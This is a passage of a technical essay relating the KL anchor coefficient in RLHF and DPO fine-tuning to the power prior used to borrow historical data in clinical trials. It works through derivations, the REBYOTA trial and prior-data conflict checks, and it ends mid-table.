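# Choosing how strongly to anchor a fine-tuned model to its reference, with methods from clinical trials

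## The two problems: leaving a reference model and borrowing from old trials

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and adjust the model to produce the kind of answers people prefer. They usually also penalise the model for moving away from a frozen earlier version, called the reference model. The weight on that penalty is the anchor coefficient, β. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference.

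Medical statisticians choose a similar number when they add the results of an old clinical trial to the analysis of a new one. One of their tools, the power prior, discounts the old results with an exponent between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which counts them in full.

### From pretraining to a reward model

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, which makes it good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, senators and stray facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the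 later stages of training, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the pretrained model on prompts paired with good answers. Preference fine-tuning follows. The best-known early version of this recipe is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to rank answers the models had produced. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, and the rankings covered 33,000. For each ranked prompt, a contractor put between four and nine answers in order. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose").

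People disagree about which answer is better. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Developers therefore need a model of choice that allows for noise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

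P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the gaps, and so the probabilities, unchanged.

The rewards are hidden, so developers estimate them by training a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. The estimates are rough. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of held-out labellers 69.6% of the time. Researchers use "proxy reward" for the score that fine-tuning optimises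 and "gold reward" for the better judgement it stands in for.

### The penalty for leaving the reference

If developers simply trained the language model to get the highest score from the reward model, it would drift towards answers that score well for bad reasons. The standard objective subtracts a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the model in training, called the policy, and π_ref is the reference model. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of each answer's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

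Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy moves to 90% on one of them. The divergence is 0.37 nats. If the reference had given that answer only 1%, the divergence would be 3.8 nats, about ten times as much. The penalty is heaviest where the policy favours answers to which the reference gave low probability. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the second move is 0.38 units of reward. At β = 1, it is 3.8, and training will not produce the move unless the average reward rises by more than that.

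In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy to the kinds of answer that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety, whereas unpenalised training might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026.

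The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, though Lambert mentions that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A raw pretrained model would be an odd choice because it gives little probability to a short answer that then stops, so the penalty would discourage the habits that supervised fine-tuning had just taught. Also, in the standard recipe, people compare answers generated by the supervised model, so the preference data cover answers typical of that model and not of the pretrained one. When a developer has a public preference dataset but not the model that generated it, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute reference on the preferred answers alone to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the data.

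That advice belongs to direct preference optimization (DPO), the method their paper introduced. DPO dispenses with the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which lets one write the reward in terms of the policy and the reference, and the policy can then be trained on preference pairs directly. The loss is

L = −E[log σ(β(m − m_ref))]

with these symbols:

- E is the average over the preference pairs in the dataset.
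- σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- β is the anchor coefficient.
- m is the policy margin, log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x): how much more probable the policy makes the preferred answer than the rejected one, on a log scale.
- m_ref is the reference margin, the same difference computed with the reference model. It is negative when the reference favours the rejected answer.

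The loss has no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint is implicit in the use of the reference model. If a pair has a reference margin of −2, for example, the reference gives the rejected answer about seven times the probability of the preferred one. Training normally starts from the reference, so at first the policy and reference margins cancel and the predicted chance of the human choice is 50%. To raise that prediction to 90%, β(m − m_ref) has to reach about 2.2, which requires the policy margin to rise by 4.4 nats with β = 0.5 and by 22 nats with β = 0.1. A larger β anchors the model more strongly in the sense that a smaller departure from the reference is enough to account for the preference.

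### Borrowing from an earlier trial

Some clinical trials cannot find enough patients to tell a real effect from chance. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, write that borrowing earlier data can reduce the sample needed, increase statistical power, and sometimes make an otherwise infeasible trial possible, as in paediatrics. They also warn that if the old and new patients differ, borrowing biases the estimate and can raise the rate of false positives.

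The phase 3 trial of REBYOTA borrowed data from an earlier trial. REBYOTA is a suspension of gut microbes from donated stool, given as an enema to stop *Clostridioides difficile* infection from coming back. Its developer, Rebiotix, had planned two placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, the large late-stage studies on which approval normally rests. But patients could already get unapproved faecal transplants, and it became increasingly hard to recruit them for a trial with a placebo arm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, acknowledged the problem and recommended that the company consider formal borrowing. *Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3* (Khanna, Assi and colleagues, 2022) therefore reports a single phase 3 trial whose main analysis included data from an earlier phase 2 trial. Treatment counted as a success if the patient went eight weeks without a recurrence.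 The phase 2 results are called the historical data, and the phase 3 results the current data.

| | REBYOTA | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2, observed | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 19 of 43 (44.2%) | 19.9 points |
| Phase 3, observed | 126 of 177 (71.2%) | 53 of 85 (62.4%) | 8.8 points |
| Phase 3, estimated with borrowing | 70.6% | 57.5% | 13.1 points |

Borrowing barely changed the estimate for treated patients. It lowered the placebo estimate by about five points, towards the poor phase 2 result, and this drop accounts for most of the increase in the estimated effect.

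The analysis put the probability that REBYOTA beats placebo at 0.991. The FDA (2022) described two thresholds in a briefing document for its advisers. The result passed the lower one, about 0.975, which represented the evidence of one adequate trial, but fell short of the upper one, about 0.9993, which would have let this one trial substitute for two. The old data raised the probability considerably, since a normal approximation to the phase 3 counts alone gives only about 0.92. The FDA approved the product in 2022.

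REBYOTA's statisticians used a Bayesian hierarchical model rather than a power prior. The model treats the success rates in the two trials as different but related, and borrows more when the trials look alike. During its review, the FDA also asked Rebiotix to make the trials more alike before modelling, by applying the phase 3 rules about which patients count to the phase 2 data. This change raised the estimated effect from 12.3 to 13.1 percentage points.

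### Priors, the power prior and effective sample size

The hierarchical model and the power prior are both Bayesian. FDA's draft recommendations, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), define the three basic terms of Bayesian statistics roughly as follows. The prior is a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, such as a success rate, before the study. The likelihood relates possible values of that quantity to the study's data. The posterior is the distribution after the study, calculated using Bayes' theorem by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling.

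An analyst who wants to use an old trial can build the prior from it. Doing so at full strength treats each old patient as equal to a new one, which is often too generous. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior in 2000 as a way to tone this down. As Chen and colleagues write it (with the parameters gathered here into one symbol, θ):

p(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ · p₀(θ)

D₀ is the historical data and L(θ | D₀) is its likelihood. The initial prior, p₀(θ), is what the analyst would have believed without the old trial, and is typically vague. The exponent a₀ is the discount exponent. At a₀ = 0 the likelihood drops out, leaving only the initial prior. At a₀ = 1 the prior for the new trial is the ordinary posterior from the old one. The analyst can fix a₀ in advance or use the normalized power prior, which treats a₀ as unknown and estimates it along with the other parameters.

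The FDA guidance describes the method a little differently, as raising a prior based on the external data to a power. The two descriptions are equivalent when the initial prior is flat.

A bare exponent is hard to judge, so statisticians translate it into an effective sample size, the number of observations that a prior is worth. For a power prior with a fixed exponent, this is approximately a₀ times n₀, the size of the historical sample. The REBYOTA placebo arms can illustrate this, although the trial itself used a hierarchical model instead. With a₀ = 0.5, the 43 phase 2 patients would count as 21.5, and half of their 19 successes would be added to the 53 successes among the 85 phase 3 patients. The placebo estimate would then be 58.7%. It would be the observed 62.4% with a₀ = 0, and 56.3% with a₀ = 1, which is the same as pooling the two arms. An exponent of about 0.7 reproduces the hierarchical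 model's estimate of 57.5%.

Whether 0.7 is too much depends on why the placebo patients did so much better the second time. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the most common diagnostic test may have let in some patients who did not have the infection, and that about a third of participants were at lower risk because they had had only one recurrence. If so, the phase 2 placebo patients came from a sicker population. Statisticians call it prior-data conflict when the observed data would be surprising if the prior were right.

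A developer choosing β faces much the same problem as a statistician choosing a₀. Each has an older source of information that is useful but possibly out of date, and a newer one that is more relevant but limited and noisy. Each must decide how much weight to give the old source relative to the new, and whether to fix that weight beforehand or let the data influence it. Statisticians have written at length about a₀, and machine-learning researchers about β, but little has been published on the link between the two problems, and there seems to be no published method that applies a power prior to preference fine-tuning. For now, any rule for β based on the trial literature is therefore an argument by analogy.

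## Translating the discount exponent into an anchor coefficient

To see how far a value of a₀ translates into a value of β, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8, but annotators prefer A 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% preference means a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39. Only the gap matters, so we can set B's reward to 0 and A's to 1.39.

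### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, the objective that developers maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all possible answers y. Dividing by β and writing r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β) puts everything under one logarithm:

J(π)/β = −Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Let Z be their sum, and define

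π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the previous line gives

J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives this old proof in full for any finite set of answers.

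To find the optimum, then, one multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales:

| β | exp(r/β) for A and B | Reference probability times that factor | Optimal probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 16 and 1 | 3.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 |

The 0.8 in the last row matches the annotators' 80% only by coincidence. At β = 0.1, the factor for A is about a million, and the optimum gives A a probability of 0.999996.

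The result is simpler in terms of margins. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal policy margin as the reference margin plus 1/β times the reward gap. In the example, the reference margin is −1.39 and the reward gap is 1.39, so the optimal margin is −1.39 + 1.39/β. This is negative for any β above 1, so the optimal policy still favours B, the answer that most annotators reject.

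Yang and colleagues' claim that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback optimise different things in such cases seems too strong. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimum whenever the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are finite, and the example agrees. At β = 2, with 80% of labels favouring A, the DPO loss is lowest when β(m − m_ref) equals 1.39, which again gives A a probability of 0.33. The condition is more useful as a warning that, at the optimum both methods share, a strong enough anchor leaves the model preferring the worse answer.

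The agreement is expected because DPO comes from the same formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes DPO as the result read in reverse. Taking logarithms of the optimum and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. No one can compute Z by summing over every possible text, but it is the same for both answers and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves β(m − m_ref), the quantity inside the DPO loss. β therefore has the same role in both methods, provided that the rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale. This condition matters for a separately trained reward model. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the optimum unchanged, so a β of 1 can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the reward.

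### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Bayes' theorem also works by multiplying and rescaling. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

The derivation starts with β = 1 and adds a yes-or-no variable for whether an answer is good. It assumes that answer y is good with probability exp(r(y)). This requires rewards to be zero or negative, which we can ensure by subtracting a constant if the rewards have a maximum. In the example, subtracting 1.39 leaves A with a reward of 0 and B with −1.39, so A is good with probability 1 and B with probability 0.25. If we draw 100 answers from the reference model and discard the bad ones, we keep all of the roughly 20 A's and about 20 of the roughly 80 B's. This even split is the optimum at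 β = 1.

No one can calculate the posterior over all possible texts, so training approximates it with the closest policy the network can represent. Maximising the penalised objective does this because it is the same as minimising the divergence between the policy and π*, as the last line of the derivation above shows. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference.

Korbak and colleagues add that the policy would collapse onto a single answer without the penalty, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In their view, the penalty is there because a language model should produce a distribution of answers.

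In this reading, β sets the exponent on the evidence, because exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β. Statisticians use the term "tempering" for raising a distribution or likelihood to a power. At β = 0.5 we square the evidence, as though two independent judges had each supplied it, and at β = 2 we take its square root, so it counts as half a judgement. The reference odds of A are 1 to 4, and the annotators' odds are 4 to 1. The optimal odds are the reference odds multiplied by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β.

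Bayes' theorem gives no reason to count evidence twice or at half weight. Korbak and colleagues handle values of β other than 1 by absorbing β into the reward, and they acknowledge that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, the settings such as β that a developer fixes before training. They also mention that average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, a pattern their perspective does not explain. The Bayesian reading explains well why the penalty has its form, but not how large β should be, which the power prior might help to determine.

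### The power prior as a compromise between two posteriors

The trial version of the example has the same two rates. In an old trial, 20 of 100 patients recovered, and in a new one, 40 of 50 did. The usual initial prior for an unknown success rate is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters behave like counts of earlier successes and failures. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows that the power prior is then another Beta distribution, to which the old trial contributes a₀ times its successes and a₀ times its failures. If the initial prior's own two parameters shrink towards zero, so that it adds nothing, the mean of the posterior is

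(40 + 20a₀) / (50 + 100a₀)

This gives 0.4 at a₀ = 1, 0.7 at a₀ = 0.1, and 0.8 at a₀ = 0. (With a uniform initial prior, the same formula gives the posterior's peak instead of its mean.)

There is a theoretical justification for discounting old data in this way. Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha (2003), in *On Optimality Properties of the Power Prior*, proved that the resulting posterior is the best compromise, in a precise sense, between ignoring the old data and pooling them with the new. Kimura and Bondell (2025), in *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data*, restate the theorem before extending it to other divergences. Let q₀ be the posterior with no borrowing and q₁ the posterior with full borrowing. Among all distributions g over the unknown parameter, the power-prior posterior minimises

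(1 − a₀) · KL(g ‖ q₀) + a₀ · KL(g ‖ q₁)

The proof resembles the one for fine-tuning. Expanding the two divergences and collecting terms gives, apart from a constant, the divergence between g and a distribution proportional to q₀^(1−a₀) · q₁^a₀, so the minimum is reached when g equals that distribution. Both q₀ and q₁ contain the initial prior and the likelihood of the new data. Since the exponents 1−a₀ and a₀ add up to 1, these two factors have exponent 1 in the product. The likelihood of the old data appears only in q₁, so it has exponent a₀. The product is therefore proportional to the power-prior posterior.

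In the trial example, q₀ has parameters 40 and 10, and q₁ has parameters 60 and 90. With a₀ = 0.1, the compromise has parameters 42 and 18, each one-tenth of the way from the unpooled value to the pooled one. Its mean is 0.7, as before.

The same algebra applies to the anchor coefficient when β is at least 1, although this is a deduction from the two formulas, not a published theorem. The two endpoints are the reference model alone and the optimum at β = 1, which counts the evidence once. The optimum at a larger β minimises a weighted sum of the divergences from these endpoints, with weights of 1 − 1/β on the first and 1/β on the second. At β = 2, the weights are equal, and the compromise between probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.33.

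Lowering a₀ moves the result from using all the data towards using the new data alone, whereas raising β moves it from using all the information towards using the reference alone. Below β = 1, the weight on the reference alone becomes negative, and the optimum lies outside the range between these two endpoints. The power prior has no equivalent because a₀ cannot go below 0.

### Tempering the evidence and tempering the prior

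Placing the two products side by side shows what does carry over:

- Power-prior posterior: L(θ | D) · L(θ | D₀)^a₀ · p₀(θ)
- Fine-tuning optimum: exp(r(y))^(1/β) · π_ref(y)

With a discount exponent a₀, the exponents on the old and new sources are a₀ and 1. With an anchor coefficient β, they are 1 and 1/β. The ratio of the old exponent to the new is a₀ in the first case and β in the second. If only relative weight mattered, a₀ would translate directly into β, and an exponent of 0.1 would become an anchor coefficient of 0.1.

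But the absolute size of the exponents matters too. The power prior weakens the old source by tempering the prior, whereas fine-tuning strengthens the evidence instead. The next table gives the probability of A when the same number is used first as β and then, with the evidence counted once, as an exponent on the reference.

| Value | Used as β, on the evidence | Used as an exponent on the reference |
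|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.999996 | 0.78 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0.8 |

The two columns agree only at 1. Lowering the exponent on the reference toward zero moves the optimum to the annotators' own rate, whereas lowering β toward zero moves it to certainty, because the weight on the evidence keeps growing.

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino study a formula that contains both exponents. They call it the "tempered and tilted" distribution:

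π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β)

Their β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the β here. Tempering raises the reference distribution to the power α, and tilting shifts it towards high-reward answers. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary KL-penalised optimum. Setting β = 1 and α = a₀ gives the second column of the table, which has the closest form to a power prior. At α = 0 the reference has no influence, and as α grows the distribution concentrates on the reference's most probable answer.

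The corresponding objective, in the notation used here, adds β(α − 1) log π_ref(y) to the reward and keeps the KL penalty unchanged. When α is below 1, this term is a bonus for answers with low probability under the reference, and it cancels part of the penalty for choosing them. Wang and colleagues also point out that the formula is a form of logarithmic opinion pool, an established way to combine experts' probability distributions by raising each to an exponent and multiplying the results. The exponents in such a pool usually add up to 1, but those in this formula can take any value.

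Their experiments suggest that the extra exponent is useful. In one, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered multiple-choice science questions with help from a simulated reward model whose accuracy the researchers could vary. They chose α and the reward's weight together, using a small set of questions with known answers. When the reward was highly accurate, the best α was close to zero. At middling accuracy it was larger, so the reference had more influence. A statistician would expect a discount exponent to behave this way. But the answers were single letters, the errors in the reward were artificial, and the method reweighted a fixed model's answers without fine-tuning. Whether a separate α would help in preference fine-tuning is still unknown.

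### More labels do not weaken the anchor

Even with the exponents in the right places, the two methods respond differently to more data. Suppose the new trial had 5,000 patients and 4,000 successes, the same 80% rate. At a₀ = 1, the estimate would rise from 0.4 to 0.79, because the 5,000 new patients far outnumber the 100 old ones. The fine-tuning optimum at β = 1 would stay at 0.5 no matter how many annotators confirmed the 80% preference.

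A likelihood is a product over patients, so it sharpens with each new one, whereas a reward is an estimate of a fixed quantity. More labels bring the estimated gap closer to its true value of 1.39, but they do not increase that value. The DPO loss also averages over preference pairs, so duplicating the whole dataset would not move its minimum. More labels make the learned reward more accurate, but nothing in the objective weakens the anchor as accuracy improves.

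One can calculate the β that would reproduce each trial estimate:

| New trial | a₀ | Trial estimate | β with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.41 |
| 4,000 of 5,000 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 4,000 of 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The same a₀ corresponds to very different values of β depending on the amount of new evidence, so any conversion rule would have to take the number of labels as an input and lower β as labels accumulate.

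A translation would also need to account for how much evidence the reference model represents. In a trial, this is the number of patients in the old trial. If the old trial had 2 successes in 10 patients, full borrowing would give an estimate of 0.7. With 200 successes in 1,000 patients, it would give 0.23, even though the old success rate is 0.2 in both cases. A reference model supplies only the rate. Its developers may know how many tokens and example answers they trained it on, but few of those bear on any given prompt, and a probability of 0.2 would look the same whether it was based on thousands of relevant examples or none.

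We can calculate an implied sample size from β, but it grows with the number of labels even when the reference model stays the same. With 50 labels and β = 1, the optimum of 0.5 is what a statistician would get by giving the reference the weight of 50 old patients. With 5,000 labels, the same optimum would take 5,000 old patients. At β = 0.5, the implied sample size is zero. Below that, no number of old patients would reproduce the optimum, because borrowing from a trial with a 20% success rate cannot push the estimate above 80%. The usual effective sample size, a₀ times n₀, therefore has no direct equivalent in fine-tuning.

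### When every label agrees

The translation fails completely when the labels are unanimous. If all 50 new patients recover, the estimate is 0.47 at a₀ = 1 and 0.87 at a₀ = 0.1. More successes would move it toward 1, but for any a₀ above zero, the 80 failures in the old trial keep it below 1.

Suppose every annotator prefers A. A Bradley-Terry probability of 100% requires an infinite reward gap, which is still infinite after dividing by β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that DPO's optimum therefore gives A a probability of 1 and B a probability of 0 at any value of β. Correspondingly, the loss −log σ(β(m − m_ref)) keeps falling as m rises, whatever β is. If just one of 50 annotators prefers B, the optimum at β = 2 gives A a probability of only 0.64.

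Labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If the true preference for A is 80%, five labels will all favour A about a third of the time. With only one label per pair, every pair is unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this case in a small experiment with three possible answers and one label for each of the three pairs. One answer beat both others, and DPO converged on it with certainty at every β they tried.

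In practice, a language model is less extreme than this. It shares its parameters across many prompts, so it cannot fit each pair independently, and developers usually stop training long before the loss reaches its limit. A separate reward model also helps because, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe, developers regularise it, which keeps the estimated gap finite. If the gap for a unanimous pair were 3, the optimum at β = 2 would be 0.53. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also finds that DPO is prone to overfitting. In its analysis, only a large β prevents this, but a large β also introduces a strong bias.

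Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), which rewards an answer for its probability of being preferred instead of for the log odds. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the anchor still constrains the model. With two answers, the optimal margin equals the reference margin plus (p − 0.5)/β, where p is the share of annotators who prefer A. If all annotators prefer A, the optimal model gives A a probability of 0.29 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 0.1.

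A value of β does not carry over even from one fine-tuning method to another. With 80% of labels favouring A and β = 1, the optimum is 0.25 under IPO and 0.5 under DPO. Papers also define β differently. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies IPO's penalty by 1/β, so a larger β in that paper means a weaker anchor.

IPO's better-behaved optimum also does not guarantee a better model. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) tuned DPO and IPO separately and found that DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers. Developers can therefore distrust β as a guarantee because of the unanimous case without concluding that DPO is the wrong method.

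### Probabilities of outputs and probabilities of parameters

Most of these failures have a common source. A power prior describes uncertainty about a parameter with one true value, such as a success rate, whereas a reference model's probabilities describe how often it gives each answer. If a statistician's estimate is 0.5, more data should eventually show whether the true value is higher or lower. But if a model answers A half the time, there may be no single correct answer to discover, since both answers might be acceptable and a developer might want the variety.

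An exponent affects these two kinds of distribution differently. With a₀ = 0.1, the prior from the old trial changes from a Beta distribution with parameters 20 and 80 to one with parameters 2 and 8. Its mean stays at 0.2 but its standard deviation triples, from 0.04 to 0.12, so the statistician holds the same belief with less confidence. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* describes a₀ as controlling the heaviness of the prior's tails. Applying an exponent of 0.1 to the reference model, however, changes the content of the prior, moving it towards an even split by raising the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.47.

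The sources also combine differently. A trial estimate is a weighted average of the old and new success rates, so it lies between them. If both trials had a success rate of 80%, the pooled rate would be 80%. In fine-tuning, the log odds add. A reference that gives A a probability of 0.8, combined with annotators who prefer A 80% of the time, produces an optimum of 0.94 at β = 1. This is reasonable if the preferences are separate evidence that A is the better answer, but it would be a mistake if they were a second estimate of how often to give A.

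A more literal translation would put the prior on the network's parameters, θ. The historical data would be the examples from supervised fine-tuning, and the current data would be the preference labels. The logarithm of the posterior would then be, apart from a constant,

log L(θ | preferences) + a₀ · log L(θ | supervised examples) + log p₀(θ)

In practice, this means continuing to train on the old examples, at a reduced weight, while training on the preferences. InstructGPT's developers did something similar in some of their models, adding the log likelihood of pretraining text to the objective alongside the KL penalty. A discount exponent used as this weight would apply to a known number of examples, and their influence would fade as preference labels accumulated, provided that the developer summed the losses instead of averaging them. But the method requires the old examples, and open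 models are often released as weights alone. A developer with only the weights can still calculate a KL penalty, but has no sample size from which to work out its strength.

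## Checking whether the reference and the preference data conflict

Before deciding how much to discount an old source, it makes sense to check whether it disagrees with the new one. Statisticians do this by predicting the new data from the prior alone, then measuring how surprising the actual data are. The closest published measure for preference data is the sign of the reference margin, which is much cruder.

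### Predicting the new trial from the old one

The statistician George Box set out the basic check in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), which divides a Bayesian model into a predictive part for criticism and a posterior part for estimation. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, write the predictive part as

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

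Here y is a possible dataset, and the integral averages its probability over the values of θ that the prior allows. The result is the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible outcome before the study begins. The check then asks how likely it was to get an outcome no more probable than the observed one:

P = Pr[p(y) ≤ p(y_observed)]

Bailey and Box count the prior as part of the model, so a small P discredits the prior and the other assumptions together. They warn that the posterior would then describe the parameters of a model that may not be relevant.

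In the running example, 20 of 100 patients recovered in the old trial and 40 of 50 in the new one. With a uniform initial prior, Beta(1, 1), and full borrowing (a₀ = 1), the check goes as follows:

1. Build the prior. Adding 20 successes and 80 failures to Beta(1, 1) gives Beta(21, 81).
2. Predict the new trial. The prior mean is 0.206, so the expected number of successes in 50 patients is 10.3. The standard deviation is 3.5. It would be 2.9 if we knew the success rate exactly, and our uncertainty about the rate adds the rest.
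3. Compare. The observed 40 successes lie 8.6 standard deviations above the prediction, and P is about one in a trillion.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, calculated with a formula in Bailey and Box, N · θ₀(1 − θ₀) · (N₀ + N)/(N₀ + 1). N is the number of new patients, θ₀ is the prior mean, and N₀ is the sum of the prior's two parameters (here 102).

The REBYOTA placebo arms are a less extreme case. Given 19 successes among 43 phase 2 patients, the expected number among the 85 phase 3 patients is 37.8, with a standard deviation of 7.7. The observed 53 is 2.0 standard deviations higher, so P is near 0.05. On this evidence alone, a statistician could reasonably argue either way about whether the groups differed.

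### Separating the prior from the rest of the model

When P is small, Box's check doesn't show whether the problem is the prior or something else in the model. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish two cases. In the first, no value of θ makes the data plausible, for instance because patients infect one another and their recoveries are not independent. In the second, some values of θ fit the data well, but the prior gives them little weight. Evans and Moshonov use the term "prior-data conflict" only for the second case. They recommend checking the prior only if the rest of the model has passed its own check.

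To check the prior, Evans and Moshonov apply Box's calculation to a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary of the data that keeps all the information about θ. In a trial that records whether each patient recovers, this is the number of recoveries. They prove that, given this summary, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on the prior, so those details can't help check it.

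Box's check can give absurd results when it includes the order of the outcomes. With a uniform prior and 50 patients, every count of successes from 0 to 50 has the same probability, 1/51. But 25 successes can occur in about 126 trillion orders, more than any other count, so each of those orders is less probable than any order with a different count. If exactly half the patients recovered, the check on the full sequence would give P = 1/51, or about 0.02, suggesting a conflict with a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely. The same check on the count gives P = 1. Bailey and Box also separate the order from the count, and use the order to test whether the outcomes are independent.

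Evans and Moshonov illustrate their method with 10 observations and a Beta(5, 20) prior, which puts most of its weight on rates below one half. Nine successes give P = 0.0001, and one success gives P = 0.74.

A large P is only weak evidence of agreement. If 15 of the 50 new patients had recovered, the success rate would have been 30%, compared with 20% in the old trial, but the result would have been only 1.4 standard deviations from the prediction. A real conflict can also be unimportant. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the estimate with the one from a noninformative prior and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter in practice. In the running example, the two estimates are 0.4 and 0.8.

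When the difference does matter, they consider it hard to justify modifying the prior until the conflict goes away. They prefer collecting more data, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. If the new success rate stayed at 80%, it would take 1,100 new patients to bring the full-borrowing estimate within five percentage points of that rate. A developer cannot rely on this remedy, because more preference labels do not weaken the anchor.

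Statisticians have since proposed other checks. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) points out that Evans and Moshonov's P can change with the choice of minimal sufficient statistic. It proposes a check that avoids this by depending on the data only through the posterior. According to *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019), there is still no definitive method of checking for conflict.

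### How discounting hides a conflict

The check gives very different answers depending on whether one applies it before or after discounting the old trial:

| a₀ | Prior | Expected successes | Standard deviation | Distance of 40 from expected, in standard deviations | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(21, 81) | 10.3 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1 | Beta(3, 9) | 12.5 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 0.0002 |
| 0.05 | Beta(2, 5) | 14.3 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 0.004 |
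| 0.015 | Beta(1.3, 2.2) | 18.6 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 25 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 1 |

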